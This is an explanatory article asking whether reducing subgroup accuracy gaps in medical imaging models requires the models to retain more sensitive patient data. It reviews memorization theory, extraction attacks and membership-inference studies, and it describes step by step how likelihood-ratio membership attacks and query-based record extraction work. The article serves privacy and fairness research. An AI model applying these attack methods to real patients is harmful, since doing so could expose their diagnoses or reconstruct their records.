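# Does fixing subgroup performance gaps require retaining more sensitive data inside models?

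## What is a subgroup performance gap, and what does it mean for a model to retain personal data?

Machine learning models often work less well for some groups of people than for others, and the usual remedies call for more data about the groups they serve badly. But data-protection law requires developers to hold no more personal data than they need and to delete it on request, and a trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data. Does closing the gap between groups mean keeping more sensitive data inside the model?

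Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where several large public datasets pair the images with patients' age and sex, and sometimes their race.

### Measuring a gap

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares a trait such as race, sex, age, disease or insurance status. A subgroup performance gap is the difference in a model's accuracy or error rates between subgroups. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) write it as Γ = |γ₀ − γ₁|, where γ₀ and γ₁ are the error rates in two groups. The error rate may be the share of all predictions that are wrong, the share of ill people the model misses, or the share of healthy people it wrongly flags.

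In an invented example, a hospital trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to spot a lung disease on chest X-rays. It uses data from 10,000 patients, 9,800 from group A and 200 from group B. On 10,000 new patients with the same mix, the classifier is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B. The gap is 10 percentage points, but it is barely visible in the overall accuracy of 89.8%.

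For this reason, researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group on which the model does worst. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) defines these groups by combining a trait with the true answer, so one two-valued trait and one yes-or-no diagnosis give four cells. In the invented hospital, the cells are the ill and healthy patients in group A and in group B. If the classifier is right for only 60% of the ill patients in group B and does better in the other cells, its worst-group accuracy is 60%.

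In real data, it can be hard to tell which subgroup a model serves worse. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a classifier on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 others. Its accuracy was 0.91 for patients under 60 and 0.84 for older patients, even though older patients supplied more of the test images. By race, it was 0.87 for White patients and 0.83 for Black patients. Yet the classifier caught 60% of the enlarged hearts among Black patients and only 43% among White patients, while also raising more false alarms among Black patients. Which group fares worse depends on whether a missed diagnosis or a false alarm does more harm.

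Small groups also make the figures less reliable, and some of any difference between the best and worst groups is due to chance. If 40 of the new group B patients are ill, a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 75%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that worst-group accuracy, because it is a minimum, tends to fall as researchers count more groups, especially when each group has few examples.

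### Why gaps arise

The most familiar explanation is that the model had too few examples from the group. Chen and colleagues make this precise by splitting the expected error in each group into three parts. Variance is the error that comes from the luck of which people ended up in the training set. Bias is the error that a given type of model makes on average, whichever sample it gets. Noise is what remains even for the best possible predictor, given the facts on record about each person. The gap is then

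Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|,

with N for noise, B for bias and V for variance. More records from a group shrink its variance. Chen and colleagues model a group's error as αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples from that group and the other symbols are constants that they fit to the data. If β were 0.5, going from 200 to 800 patients in group B would halve the first term. It would not touch δ, which contains the noise and whatever bias survives unlimited data. To reduce noise, a developer has to record more variables about each person.

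That curve assumes that the new records resemble the old ones, but they often come from a different source. In the intensive-care experiments of *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), adding more samples did not reliably produce larger gains for a subgroup, and the amount of subgroup data in a source was a poor predictor of whether adding that source would help. Models also don't always perform worse on small groups. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model for predicting long-term opioid use after surgery. It scored substantially better on Black patients, who made up less than 5% of the sample, than on White patients. The difference shrank once the researchers matched patients on their characteristics, so part of it came from who was in each group.

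Some groups present harder cases. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained models to outline breast tumors on MRI scans, using 349 patients from each of three age bands. The models still did worse on the youngest patients than on the oldest, scoring 0.730 against 0.770 on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. Giving every age band the same mix of easy and hard cases only narrowed the gap from 0.040 to 0.036. Tumors in the youngest group were on average 66% larger and varied more in size, and Parikh, Das and Feragen conclude that these cases are qualitatively different.

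The labels, the "right answers" a model learns from, can also be worse for one group. When Parikh and colleagues trained on outlines drawn by software instead of by radiologists, the gap widened by 66%. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) notes that label errors are common in medical imaging, because experts disagree and because developers often use language models to extract diagnoses from written reports.

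Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, show that mislabeling one group does more harm when a model can easily tell the groups apart. In each of eleven combinations of dataset and trait, they marked a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy. They also measured how well a model could tell the groups apart from the images alone, using the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The false labels did no significant harm where this AUC was below 0.9. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabeled group. A model that can recognize that group can learn a separate rule for it, errors included. Otherwise, the model has to use one rule for everyone, and the other group's correct labels help.

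A model may also rely on a cue that is reliable for one group but misleading for another. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so a drain on an X-ray is a good sign of the diagnosis, even though the lung may no longer be collapsed. Among patients without a collapsed lung in one dataset examined in *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024), 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. The classifier's performance differed significantly between men and women on the natural mix of patients, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers equalized the share with drains. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports signs of the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model that links medical images with text.

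Finally, a gap can arise after training, when a developer picks the score above which a patient is classified as ill. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models on patients of one Boston hospital. The AUC did not differ significantly between race groups in any model, although a difference had to exceed roughly 0.08 to count as significant. False alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models. In the median model, the race group with the highest rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 healthy X-rays than the group with the lowest. One group's scores were higher overall, so a single cutoff produced different false alarm rates.

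Only one of these causes, having too few examples, is clearly a shortage of data. A developer can correct labels, remove a misleading cue or move a cutoff without adding patients to the dataset, though some of these fixes require knowing which group each patient belongs to.

### What "more sensitive data" can mean

"More sensitive data" could mean three things. The hospital could collect more records, such as X-rays and diagnoses from another 600 patients in group B, or more facts about each patient. It could collect group labels, which record who belongs to group B. Or its classifier could retain more information about the individuals in its training data.

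Measuring a subgroup performance gap doesn't require the model to retain the data used to measure it. A hospital that wants to know whether its classifier has a gap needs records from some group B patients, with group labels, but it can keep them in a separate test set that is never used for training. Few developers publish results by subgroup. According to *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a June 2026 review, only 77 of 545 validation studies of commercial radiology products reported performance by sex, age or race or ethnicity.

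During training, a program repeatedly runs X-rays through the classifier, compares its outputs with the known diagnoses, and slightly adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the errors. These numbers are called parameters, and even a small image classifier has more than a million of them. Only the parameters are needed to run the classifier, so the hospital can delete every X-ray when training ends. The parameters don't contain image files, but every training image affected their values.

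One patient usually has a negligible effect. But if the hospital trains the classifier twice, once with a certain group B patient and once without her, and only the version trained with her classifies her X-ray correctly, then that version has memorized her. Memorization here means that a model's behavior on an example depends on that example having been in the training data.

In a membership inference attack, an outsider who has a person's record tries to tell whether a developer used it to train a model. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) explains that models are often slightly more confident on examples from their training data than on new ones. So the attacker submits the record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models trained with and without the record.

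The attack is measured by its true positive rate, the share of members it labels as members, and its false positive rate, the share of non-members it labels as members. In the most exposed setup audited in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), the attack caught 12.4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, it would flag 1,240 of the invented hospital's 10,000 training patients and 10 of 10,000 outsiders. It would miss most members, but almost all of its flags would be correct. If the attacker instead screened a million outsiders along with the members, false alarms would rise to 1,000 and only about 55% of the flags would be correct. Askari and Golnari also had the advantage of 200 comparison models trained on the same pool of patients. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models with a single comparison model and reached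 AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65, modest averages that hide large differences between patients.

Learning that someone was in a model's training set can reveal sensitive information about them, though it may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so anyone who confirms that a person was in that data learns the diagnosis.

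Extraction is a more direct attack, in which someone gets a model to reproduce its training data. Researchers have done this with language models and image generators. A classifier that returns only a score reveals much less to an attacker, so studies of diagnostic models concentrate on membership.

How much a model leaks depends on more than how much data the developer collected. Askari and Golnari trained the same small network on the same patients for either 5 or 30 passes through the data. The AUC for diagnosis was 0.770 in both cases, but the AUC of the membership attack was 0.694 after 5 passes and 0.907 after 30.

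### Traces of people and knowledge of traits

A model can also retain information about a group without retaining any about its individual members. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from hospitals not used in training. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could pick out Black patients from a chest X-ray model's internal features with an AUC of 0.78, even though the model's developers had not trained it to recognize demographic traits. Three radiologists who looked at the same images did little better than guessing.

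A model whose features reveal a patient's sex, race or age poses a privacy risk mainly to the person whose X-ray someone feeds into it, who may never have been in the training data. Membership inference, an attack that tries to detect whether someone's data was used in training, threatens the people in the training data. Askari and Golnari tested whether the two risks are related by measuring, for each patient, how clearly the model's features revealed sex, race and age and how easily the attack recognized that patient. On their main dataset, all 72 associations were statistically equivalent to zero.

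They then erased the demographic information that a simple linear classifier could read from the features. For one network, the attack's AUC hardly changed, going from 0.698 to 0.700. The rate at which that network called ill patients healthy had been 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and the difference fell to 5.4 points. The erasure was incomplete, and the experiment covered only small classifiers built on top of fixed image models, so larger systems trained end to end may behave differently. Still, the gap narrowed in this case without any more records and with no meaningful change in how exposed the patients were.

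### The two legal principles

EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It protects some kinds more strictly as special category data, including data about health and ethnic origin. Under the principle of data minimization, developers may use only personal data that are adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for their purpose. The right to erasure lets people have their personal data deleted under certain conditions.

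Both are fairly easy to apply to a folder of X-rays. If a patient from group B asks the invented hospital to erase her data, it can delete her image, diagnosis and group label the same day. But the classifier's parameters stay the same, and if it memorized her data, an attacker can still detect that. Regulators have had to consider separately whether the law also covers the parameters.

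## Does accuracy on rare groups depend on memorizing individuals?

The group B patient who asked the invented hospital to erase her data would have less to worry about if its classifier had never memorized her. But Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that, for many kinds of data, a classifier that memorized nobody would be less accurate for patients like her.

Feldman wanted to explain why neural networks fit their training data so closely. They typically get 95% to 100% of their training examples right, even when they are right on only 50% to 80% of new ones. The examples they fit include mislabeled images and oddities that no general rule could account for, so the networks must have memorized them. Feldman proposed that this memorization, which textbooks treat as a fault, improves accuracy on new cases when the data contain many rare kinds of example.

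### The value of a single example

Feldman measures memorization by comparing models trained with and without an example:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i]

In the formula, A is the training algorithm, S is the training set, xᵢ is a patient's X-ray, yᵢ is its recorded diagnosis, and h is the trained classifier. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as the random numbers a network starts from. If 95% of classifiers trained with a patient's X-ray label it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.75. Feldman treats a label as memorized when the score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5. The score applies only to the label and does not measure whether the classifier retains the image.

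The argument treats the data as a mixture of many subpopulations. A subpopulation is a set of cases so alike that the right answer for one is a good guide to the others, such as X-rays of children with a particular heart defect. Subpopulations are usually much smaller than subgroups such as women or people over 60, and they may not match any category a doctor would name. A few are common and many are rare, which gives the data a "long tail".

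A training set drawn from such data will contain exactly one example of some subpopulations. If the other examples don't help predict that example's label, a model can label it correctly only by memorizing it. Whether memorizing it is worthwhile depends on how often similar cases will appear later, which can't be determined from a single example.

Suppose half of the hospital's patients come from 5,000 rare kinds of case, each making up 1 in 10,000 patients. The other half are one-offs, from 50 million kinds that each make up 1 in 100 million. Among 10,000 training patients, about 1,840 will be the only example of one of the rare kinds, and about 5,000 will be one-offs. These two groups look the same in the training data because each kind appears only once.

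The 1,840 rare kinds will account for 18.4% of the hospital's future patients. A classifier that memorized their labels will classify these patients correctly. One that ignored every example seen only once can only guess whether they are ill or healthy, so its overall accuracy will be about 9 percentage points lower. Memorizing the 5,000 one-offs barely improves accuracy, since only 0.005% of future patients will resemble any of them. But nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 1,840, so the classifier has to memorize all 6,840 to avoid the loss.

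### What it costs not to memorize

Feldman turned this reasoning into an inequality:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

The price of each such mistake is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where n is the number of training examples, α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is an average over the possible frequencies. The chance that a subpopulation with frequency α supplies exactly one of n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. The formula uses those chances as weights and averages α. So τ₁ is the share of future cases that a subpopulation should supply, given that it appeared once in training. In the hospital example it is about 0.27 in 10,000, because roughly 27% of the single examples belong to a 1-in-10,000 kind.

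The proof splits the expected error into a part from subpopulations with no training example, where no algorithm can do better than predict the most likely label, and a part from subpopulations that appear in the training set. Feldman first assumes that every recorded label is correct, so a model that contradicts one is wrong about that whole subpopulation. This adds the subpopulation's expected frequency to the expected error. That frequency depends only on how often the subpopulation appeared in the training set, because the labels carry no information about frequencies. The expected error is therefore lowest for an algorithm that fits every training example. Getting an example wrong adds τ₁ if its subpopulation appeared once, and a corresponding amount if it appeared twice or more.

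Feldman calculated how much accuracy an algorithm loses by not fitting examples that are the only one of their kind, using a Zipf distribution, a standard long-tail model in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and τ₁, the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once, is at least about 0.47/n. Multiplying τ₁ by the number of these examples gives a loss of about 8 percentage points. With ten possible labels, the loss is about 7 points, because a random guess is right a tenth of the time. The best possible algorithm has an error of about 15% on this problem, so one that fits none of these examples has an error of about 22%.

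Feldman's result requires some subpopulations to have a frequency near 1/n. Otherwise, ignoring single examples has a negligible effect on accuracy, even when there are many of them. The labels must also be hard to predict from the rest of the data, and fitting one example must change the model's predictions for others of its kind. Feldman proves that this last condition holds for some linear classifiers when the subpopulations are distinct enough, and argues that neural networks are likely to behave the same way.

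### Removing the memorized examples

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Measuring memorization directly would mean retraining a network many times without each image in turn, which for 50,000 images takes millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the images. Any given image was therefore missing from the training data of about 600 networks. An image's memorization score was how much more often the networks trained with it labeled it correctly than the networks trained without it. They did the same with 4,000 networks on each of two smaller datasets, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

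On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had memorization scores of 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang trained networks without those images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The difference is small, but if the memorized images had been mostly errors and oddities, removing them should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

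In a more telling test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image that networks labeled correctly much more often when the training image was present. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had a large effect. Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the overall loss. So the memorized images were helping networks label a few specific new images, as the theory predicts.

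Some of that help came from flaws in the datasets. The strongest pairs were nearly always duplicates or photographs taken together, which would not happen if the test images were new. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed different scenes that looked alike. On MNIST, where each digit has thousands of similar examples, there were only 35 pairs.

### Suppressing memorization during training

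Removing images takes away everything a network could have learned from them. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the images and tried to stop the network from memorizing them. They gave every training image a random label and added an extra output layer that learned to predict this label from the network's internal features. Since the labels are random, the layer can succeed only if the features carry details specific to each image. On ImageNet, it picked the right label out of 100,000 about 70% of the time. They then trained the rest of the network to make the extra layer fail.

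Suppressing memorization raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On smaller random subsets of ImageNet, suppression stopped helping, although the networks memorized more there. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, it lowered test accuracy. Part of that drop came from test images that duplicate training images, where memorization helps. Suppression did less harm on a version of the dataset that replaced those duplicates with new images.

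The most relevant experiment for small groups used a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. With memorization suppressed, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 images. Larger classes sometimes gained and sometimes didn't. The penalty on memorization was ten times as strong as the one that worked best on the full ImageNet, so a milder one might have done less damage. Even so, the results suggest that a network relies on image-specific details when it has few images of a class, but can do without them, and may even improve, when it has plenty of each class.

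These results don't directly confirm Feldman's inequality, though, because Becker and colleagues measure something else. When they scored the CIFAR-100 images both ways, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.08. Suppose two group B patients have almost identical, very unusual X-rays. A classifier trained without one X-ray can still learn the answer from the other, so both get a low score from Feldman's formula, even though a classifier trained on both may retain details of each.

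The network still memorized images even though its accuracy on ImageNet improved. The penalty applied only to the last of its 12 layers, and image-specific information increased in layers 2 to 6. When Becker and colleagues penalized every layer, they suppressed this information at each layer's output, but test accuracy no longer improved. The last-layer penalty lowered the accuracy of a membership inference attack only from 64.3% to 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%.

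### Rare features in new combinations

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorizing a patient's example can help with cases unlike any in the training data, as well as with patients of the same rare kind. They begin with a linear model, which predicts by adding up one weight for each feature that is present. Suppose a rare feature appears in only one training example, alongside common features whose weights the model has already learned from other examples. Fitting that example exactly then determines the rare feature's weight. Once the model has learned two rare features this way, it can handle a new case that combines them, even if no training example contained both.

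One experiment tested whether memorizing rare examples reduces error on new cases, using small image networks trained to add the values of three pictured digits. The training data also included ten unfamiliar handwritten characters, each with a value from 0 to 9 and each used in exactly one example. Each test case contained two of these characters. For the three network designs that process each picture separately, the test loss, a measure of error, was between 0.14 and 0.18 when the networks memorized their training data, and between 0.64 and 2.87 when a strong penalty on large parameters prevented memorization. A fourth design, which mixes the pictures together from the start, had a loss of about 23 either way.

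This evidence is limited because the theory covers only linear models, the test reused the exact characters from training, and a strong penalty on parameters can harm a network in ways other than preventing memorization. Zhou and colleagues also note that memorization can hurt when a rare feature comes with a wrong label. If the effect carries over to medical data, memorizing one patient with a rare implant and another with a rare lung disease could help the hospital diagnose a third patient who has both. Failing to memorize would then reduce accuracy more than Feldman's formula suggests.

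### Telling rare cases from errors

The claim that models must memorize useless examples along with useful ones assumes that nothing distinguishes the two. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, applies this assumption to wrong labels, stating that mislabeled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations during training.

Feldman extends the inequality to data with some wrong labels. Fitting a single example still reduces error if its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, though the benefit shrinks as that margin narrows. But in a common subpopulation, a model can learn the right answer from the other examples, so memorizing a wrong label can only do harm. Becker and colleagues found the same in practice. When they gave 10% of ImageNet's training images wrong labels, suppression made the network fit fewer of those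 labels. Its accuracy on correctly labeled training images stayed high, and its test accuracy improved.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers too often fail to distinguish unusual but valid examples from erroneous ones. Suppressing both to protect privacy also discards the unusual examples that a model needs to be fair. They describe an earlier proposal for telling the two kinds apart, based on how much models disagree about an example and how easily small, deliberate changes to the input mislead the models.

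A hospital also has information that isn't in the training set. A radiologist can reread the 6,840 X-rays that are the only example of their kind and correct wrong diagnoses, and disease registries show which conditions are likely to recur. If the hospital could pick out the 5,000 one-offs, it could drop them and lose almost no accuracy. But to stay that accurate, the classifier would still have to memorize the other 1,840 patients, because their labels are correct and useful.

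### A subgroup is more than one example

Group B makes up 2% of the invented hospital's patients, which is 200 times the 1-in-10,000 frequency at which single examples matter. The theory therefore doesn't imply that the classifier has to memorize group B patients in general. Many of them will have common conditions that look much the same in other patients, and the classifier can learn those conditions from all the patients who have them.

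A smaller group tends to have a larger share of patients who are the only example of their kind. Feldman compared two groups with 50,000 and 10,000 training examples. The groups have nothing in common, and each has 5,000 subpopulations with Zipf frequencies and ten possible labels. A perfect learner would have an error of 1.8% on the larger group and 11.3% on the smaller. Capping every example's memorization score at 0.5 adds at least about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. Any technique that limits memorization, including differential privacy, should therefore increase error more for the smaller group.

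In the same calculation, memorization can close only a small part of the gap. The perfect learner memorizes every useful example and still has a gap of 9.5 points. If the cap adds exactly the minimum to each error, the gap grows to 11.5 points, so lifting the cap removes only 2 points. The other 9.5 come from subpopulations that don't appear in the training set at all, and only more examples can help with those.

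More examples would also reduce the need to memorize. Under Feldman's assumptions, about 1,260 of the smaller group's 10,000 patients are each the only example of their kind. If the hospital had 50,000 patients from that group instead, the number would fall to about 1,020.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the groups have nothing in common. If an enlarged heart looks the same in both, the model learns about the smaller group from examples of the larger one, and limiting memorization reduces accuracy less. The calculation fits better where the cases differ between groups, as with the breast tumors of the youngest patients in the study by Parikh and colleagues. Feldman's theory does not cover gaps caused by worse labels, a misleading cue or a badly placed cutoff.

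### Memorizing a label and memorizing a record

Feldman's theory is about memorizing labels. For the hospital's classifier, each label is just "ill" or "healthy". A label can be sensitive, and memorizing it may be enough to reveal that a patient was in the training data. But a model could memorize the label of every X-ray without retaining enough to reconstruct any of them.

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, studied when a model has to retain the training records themselves. In one of their tasks, each record is a list of yes-or-no features. Every subpopulation has a few features that are the same for all its members, and the rest are random. The model has to identify which subpopulation a new record belongs to. If it has seen only one example of a subpopulation, it can't distinguish the shared features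 from the random ones, so to recognize the next member reliably it has to retain nearly all of that example's features, most of which are irrelevant.

Their main theorem measures this as the information that a model M gives about its training set X to someone who already knows the true distribution P of the whole population:

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd)

Here n is the number of records and d is the number of features in each. Ω means that the information grows at least in proportion to nd, the size of the whole dataset. This holds for every algorithm with near-optimal accuracy on these tasks. For some of these tasks, Brown and colleagues prove that a near-optimal model must encode a large set of its training records almost completely.

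They also showed that an attacker can extract training records from a model. They generated 500 records with 1,000 features each, from 500 subpopulations, and trained simple classifiers on them. The attacker could only submit queries to the model and knew the label of a subpopulation that had one training record. The attacker started with a random list of features, tried "yes" and "no" for each one in turn, and kept whichever made the model more confident in that label. Against a logistic regression model, this recovered every feature of the attacked records. Against a small neural network, it recovered 94%, and a variant of the attack recovered about 98%.

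Brown and colleagues conclude that in such tasks an accurate model has to memorize the data most likely to be sensitive, which are unique records from small subpopulations, including their irrelevant details. It is uncertain how far this applies to X-rays. The tasks are artificial, and the proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, so nothing learned from one helps with another. In real images, many patients share the same anatomy, so a model can learn from all of them which details matter. Brown and colleagues also note that a learner that already knew the full distribution would not need to retain anything about the training set. A hospital that starts from a model trained on other X-rays has some, but far from all, of that knowledge.

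The amount of detail a model must retain also falls quickly as a subpopulation gains examples. In the yes-or-no task, the model can discard any feature on which two members of a subpopulation differ, because the whole subpopulation can't share it. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated that, in this task, the amount a model must still retain about a subpopulation's n records is roughly proportional to d/2²ⁿ, as long as n is no larger than about the logarithm of d. Within that range, each additional record cuts the amount to about a quarter.

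Continuous measurements that vary around a typical value for each subpopulation need more examples for the same effect. Feldman and colleagues find that the amount retained falls only in proportion to d/n for this kind of data, so going from one patient to four would cut it to a quarter, compared with about a 64th in the yes-or-no task. They prove that no accurate algorithm can do substantially better in either case. These totals cover all of a subpopulation's records together, so the average amount retained about each patient falls even faster.

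## Whose data do trained models expose most?

Feldman's theory predicts that accurate models memorize their rarest examples, so patients with unusual records should be the easiest to detect in the training data. Testing this requires measuring each patient's risk separately, which Knolle and colleagues did on seven clinical datasets using the likelihood-ratio attack, the current state of the art in membership inference.

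### How the attack works

Suppose an outsider has the X-ray and diagnosis of a group B patient and wants to know whether the invented hospital trained its classifier on them. The outsider submits the X-ray, and the classifier gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 80%. The outsider can infer little from that number alone, because some X-rays are easy for any classifier and others are hard. The outsider also needs to know how this X-ray would score if the patient had been in the training data and if she had not.

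The attacker first trains reference models, which should resemble the hospital's classifier in design and training data. Only half of them are trained on the patient's X-ray. Each model gives the correct diagnosis a slightly different probability, because training is partly random and the other patients in the training data differ from model to model.

Next, the attacker converts each probability p into ln(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities bunch up near 100%, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker calculates the mean and variance for each half of the reference models, which gives one curve for the confidence of models trained on this patient and another for models that weren't.

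Finally, the attacker compares the hospital's classifier with both curves. Suppose the models trained without the patient center on a probability of 60% and those trained with her on 85%. On the converted scale, these are 0.41 and 1.73. If both curves have a standard deviation of 0.6 on that scale, the classifier's 80%, which converts to 1.39, is about 3.2 times as likely under the second curve as under the first. If that ratio exceeds a cutoff, the attacker labels the patient a member. A higher cutoff gives fewer false alarms but misses more members.

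The original version of the attack needs more than 100 reference models. A newer version needs only one or two, because the attacker also submits similar records to the target model and compares the outputs. Knolle and colleagues used the newer version on the two public chest X-ray models and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They trained no models themselves, since a third public model served as their only reference, and the attack runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

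Those two AUCs may partly reflect differences between hospitals rather than memorization. Each model was trained on X-rays from one hospital, and the non-members all came from the other. A model may be more confident on images from its own hospital whether or not it has seen them. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge the difference between the two sources and point out that a real attacker would face a similar mixture.

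Hospitals sometimes train a shared model while each keeps its own records. This does not protect against the attack, because the attacker only needs answers from the finished model.

### Risk for each patient

An ordinary audit attacks one model and pools the results for all records into a single AUC. Knolle and colleagues instead trained 200 target models per dataset, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 100 others. They could then calculate an AUC for a single record x:

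AUC(x) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁² are the mean and variance of the converted confidence among models trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀² are the same for models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. This probability is 0.94 for the group B patient above and 0.57 for a patient with a typical X-ray, whose two curves center on 96.5% and 97% with the same spread.

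Many patients had several records, and recognizing one of them is enough to establish that the patient was in the training data. So Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest AUC among their records. They also trained each model on either all or none of a patient's records. Their early experiments had split the data by record, which underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records, because a model that had not seen one of a patient's X-rays could still have learned from a nearly identical one.

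The datasets were two collections of chest X-rays, skin images, photographs of the back of the eye, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency department records. They ranged in size from 16,523 skin images to 418,007 emergency records. The models were small, with about 1.5 million parameters, and Knolle and colleagues took steps to prevent overfitting, which is known to make attacks easier.

In every dataset, the pooled attack did little better than guessing, yet a small number of patients were highly vulnerable. A few such patients barely raise the average. If 1 patient in 100 has an AUC of 0.99 and the others have 0.51, the mean is 0.515. Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that privacy has little meaning if it only works on average.

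Some patients remained vulnerable even when the attacker had only part of their record. For the emergency records, Knolle and colleagues kept only 20 of 64 variables, covering age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. For the electrocardiograms, they kept one of the 12 signals. The attack generally became less successful, but it still had a high AUC for some patients.

### Larger models

Knolle and colleagues counted the skin images with an AUC of at least 0.95, treating each one as a separate patient because the dataset doesn't identify patients. They found none with the smallest network and 1 in 10,000 with a larger network of the same type. With a vision transformer, a bigger and more recent kind of network, they found 1 in 1,000, which rose to 1 in 10 when the same transformer worked on sharper images.

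The last of these steps, a hundredfold increase, came from doubling the width and height of the images from 64 to 128 pixels. The transformer had also trained on more than 14 million everyday photographs before training on any skin images. So the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of parameters, although the general direction is clear.

Diagnosis improved along with exposure on this dataset. Knolle and colleagues see this as support for Feldman's long-tail theory and conclude that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, especially for rare diseases. On one of their chest X-ray datasets, larger models also exposed more patients, though fewer than on the skin images. But the transformers diagnosed worse than the smaller networks there, so greater exposure did not always come with better accuracy.

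### Which groups are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues took the 1% of records with the highest AUCs in each dataset and checked which subgroups they came from. If all groups were equally exposed, a group that supplied 10% of all records would also supply about 10% of the most exposed ones. On the four largest datasets, the shares differed from this expectation by a statistically significant amount in 13 of 17 tests.

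The table shows their main figures for emergency records and mammograms. The last column follows from the third. The most exposed set contains 1% of all records, so a group with 126% more records there than expected has 2.26% of its records in it.

| Dataset | Group | Records in the most exposed 1%, relative to expectation | Share of the group's records in that 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Black patients | +31% | 1.3% |
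| Emergency records | Patients with Medicaid | +126% | 2.3% |
| Emergency records | Patients with cancer | +18% | 1.2% |
| Mammograms | Benign finding | +60% | 1.6% |
| Mammograms | Finding suspicious for cancer | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | +90% | 1.9% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | +755% | 8.6% |

Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, were more than twice as likely as the average patient to have a record among the most exposed, but about 98% of their records were not. The differences among mammograms were much larger. Knolle and colleagues trained the mammogram models only to predict breast density, so the models received information about tumors only through the images. Mammograms with suspicious findings were still among the most exposed, probably because they are rare in a dataset of mostly healthy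 screening images.

The most exposed 1% is defined by rank, so being in it doesn't guarantee that an attack would succeed. With the smallest network, no skin image reached an AUC of 0.95, even in the top 1%.

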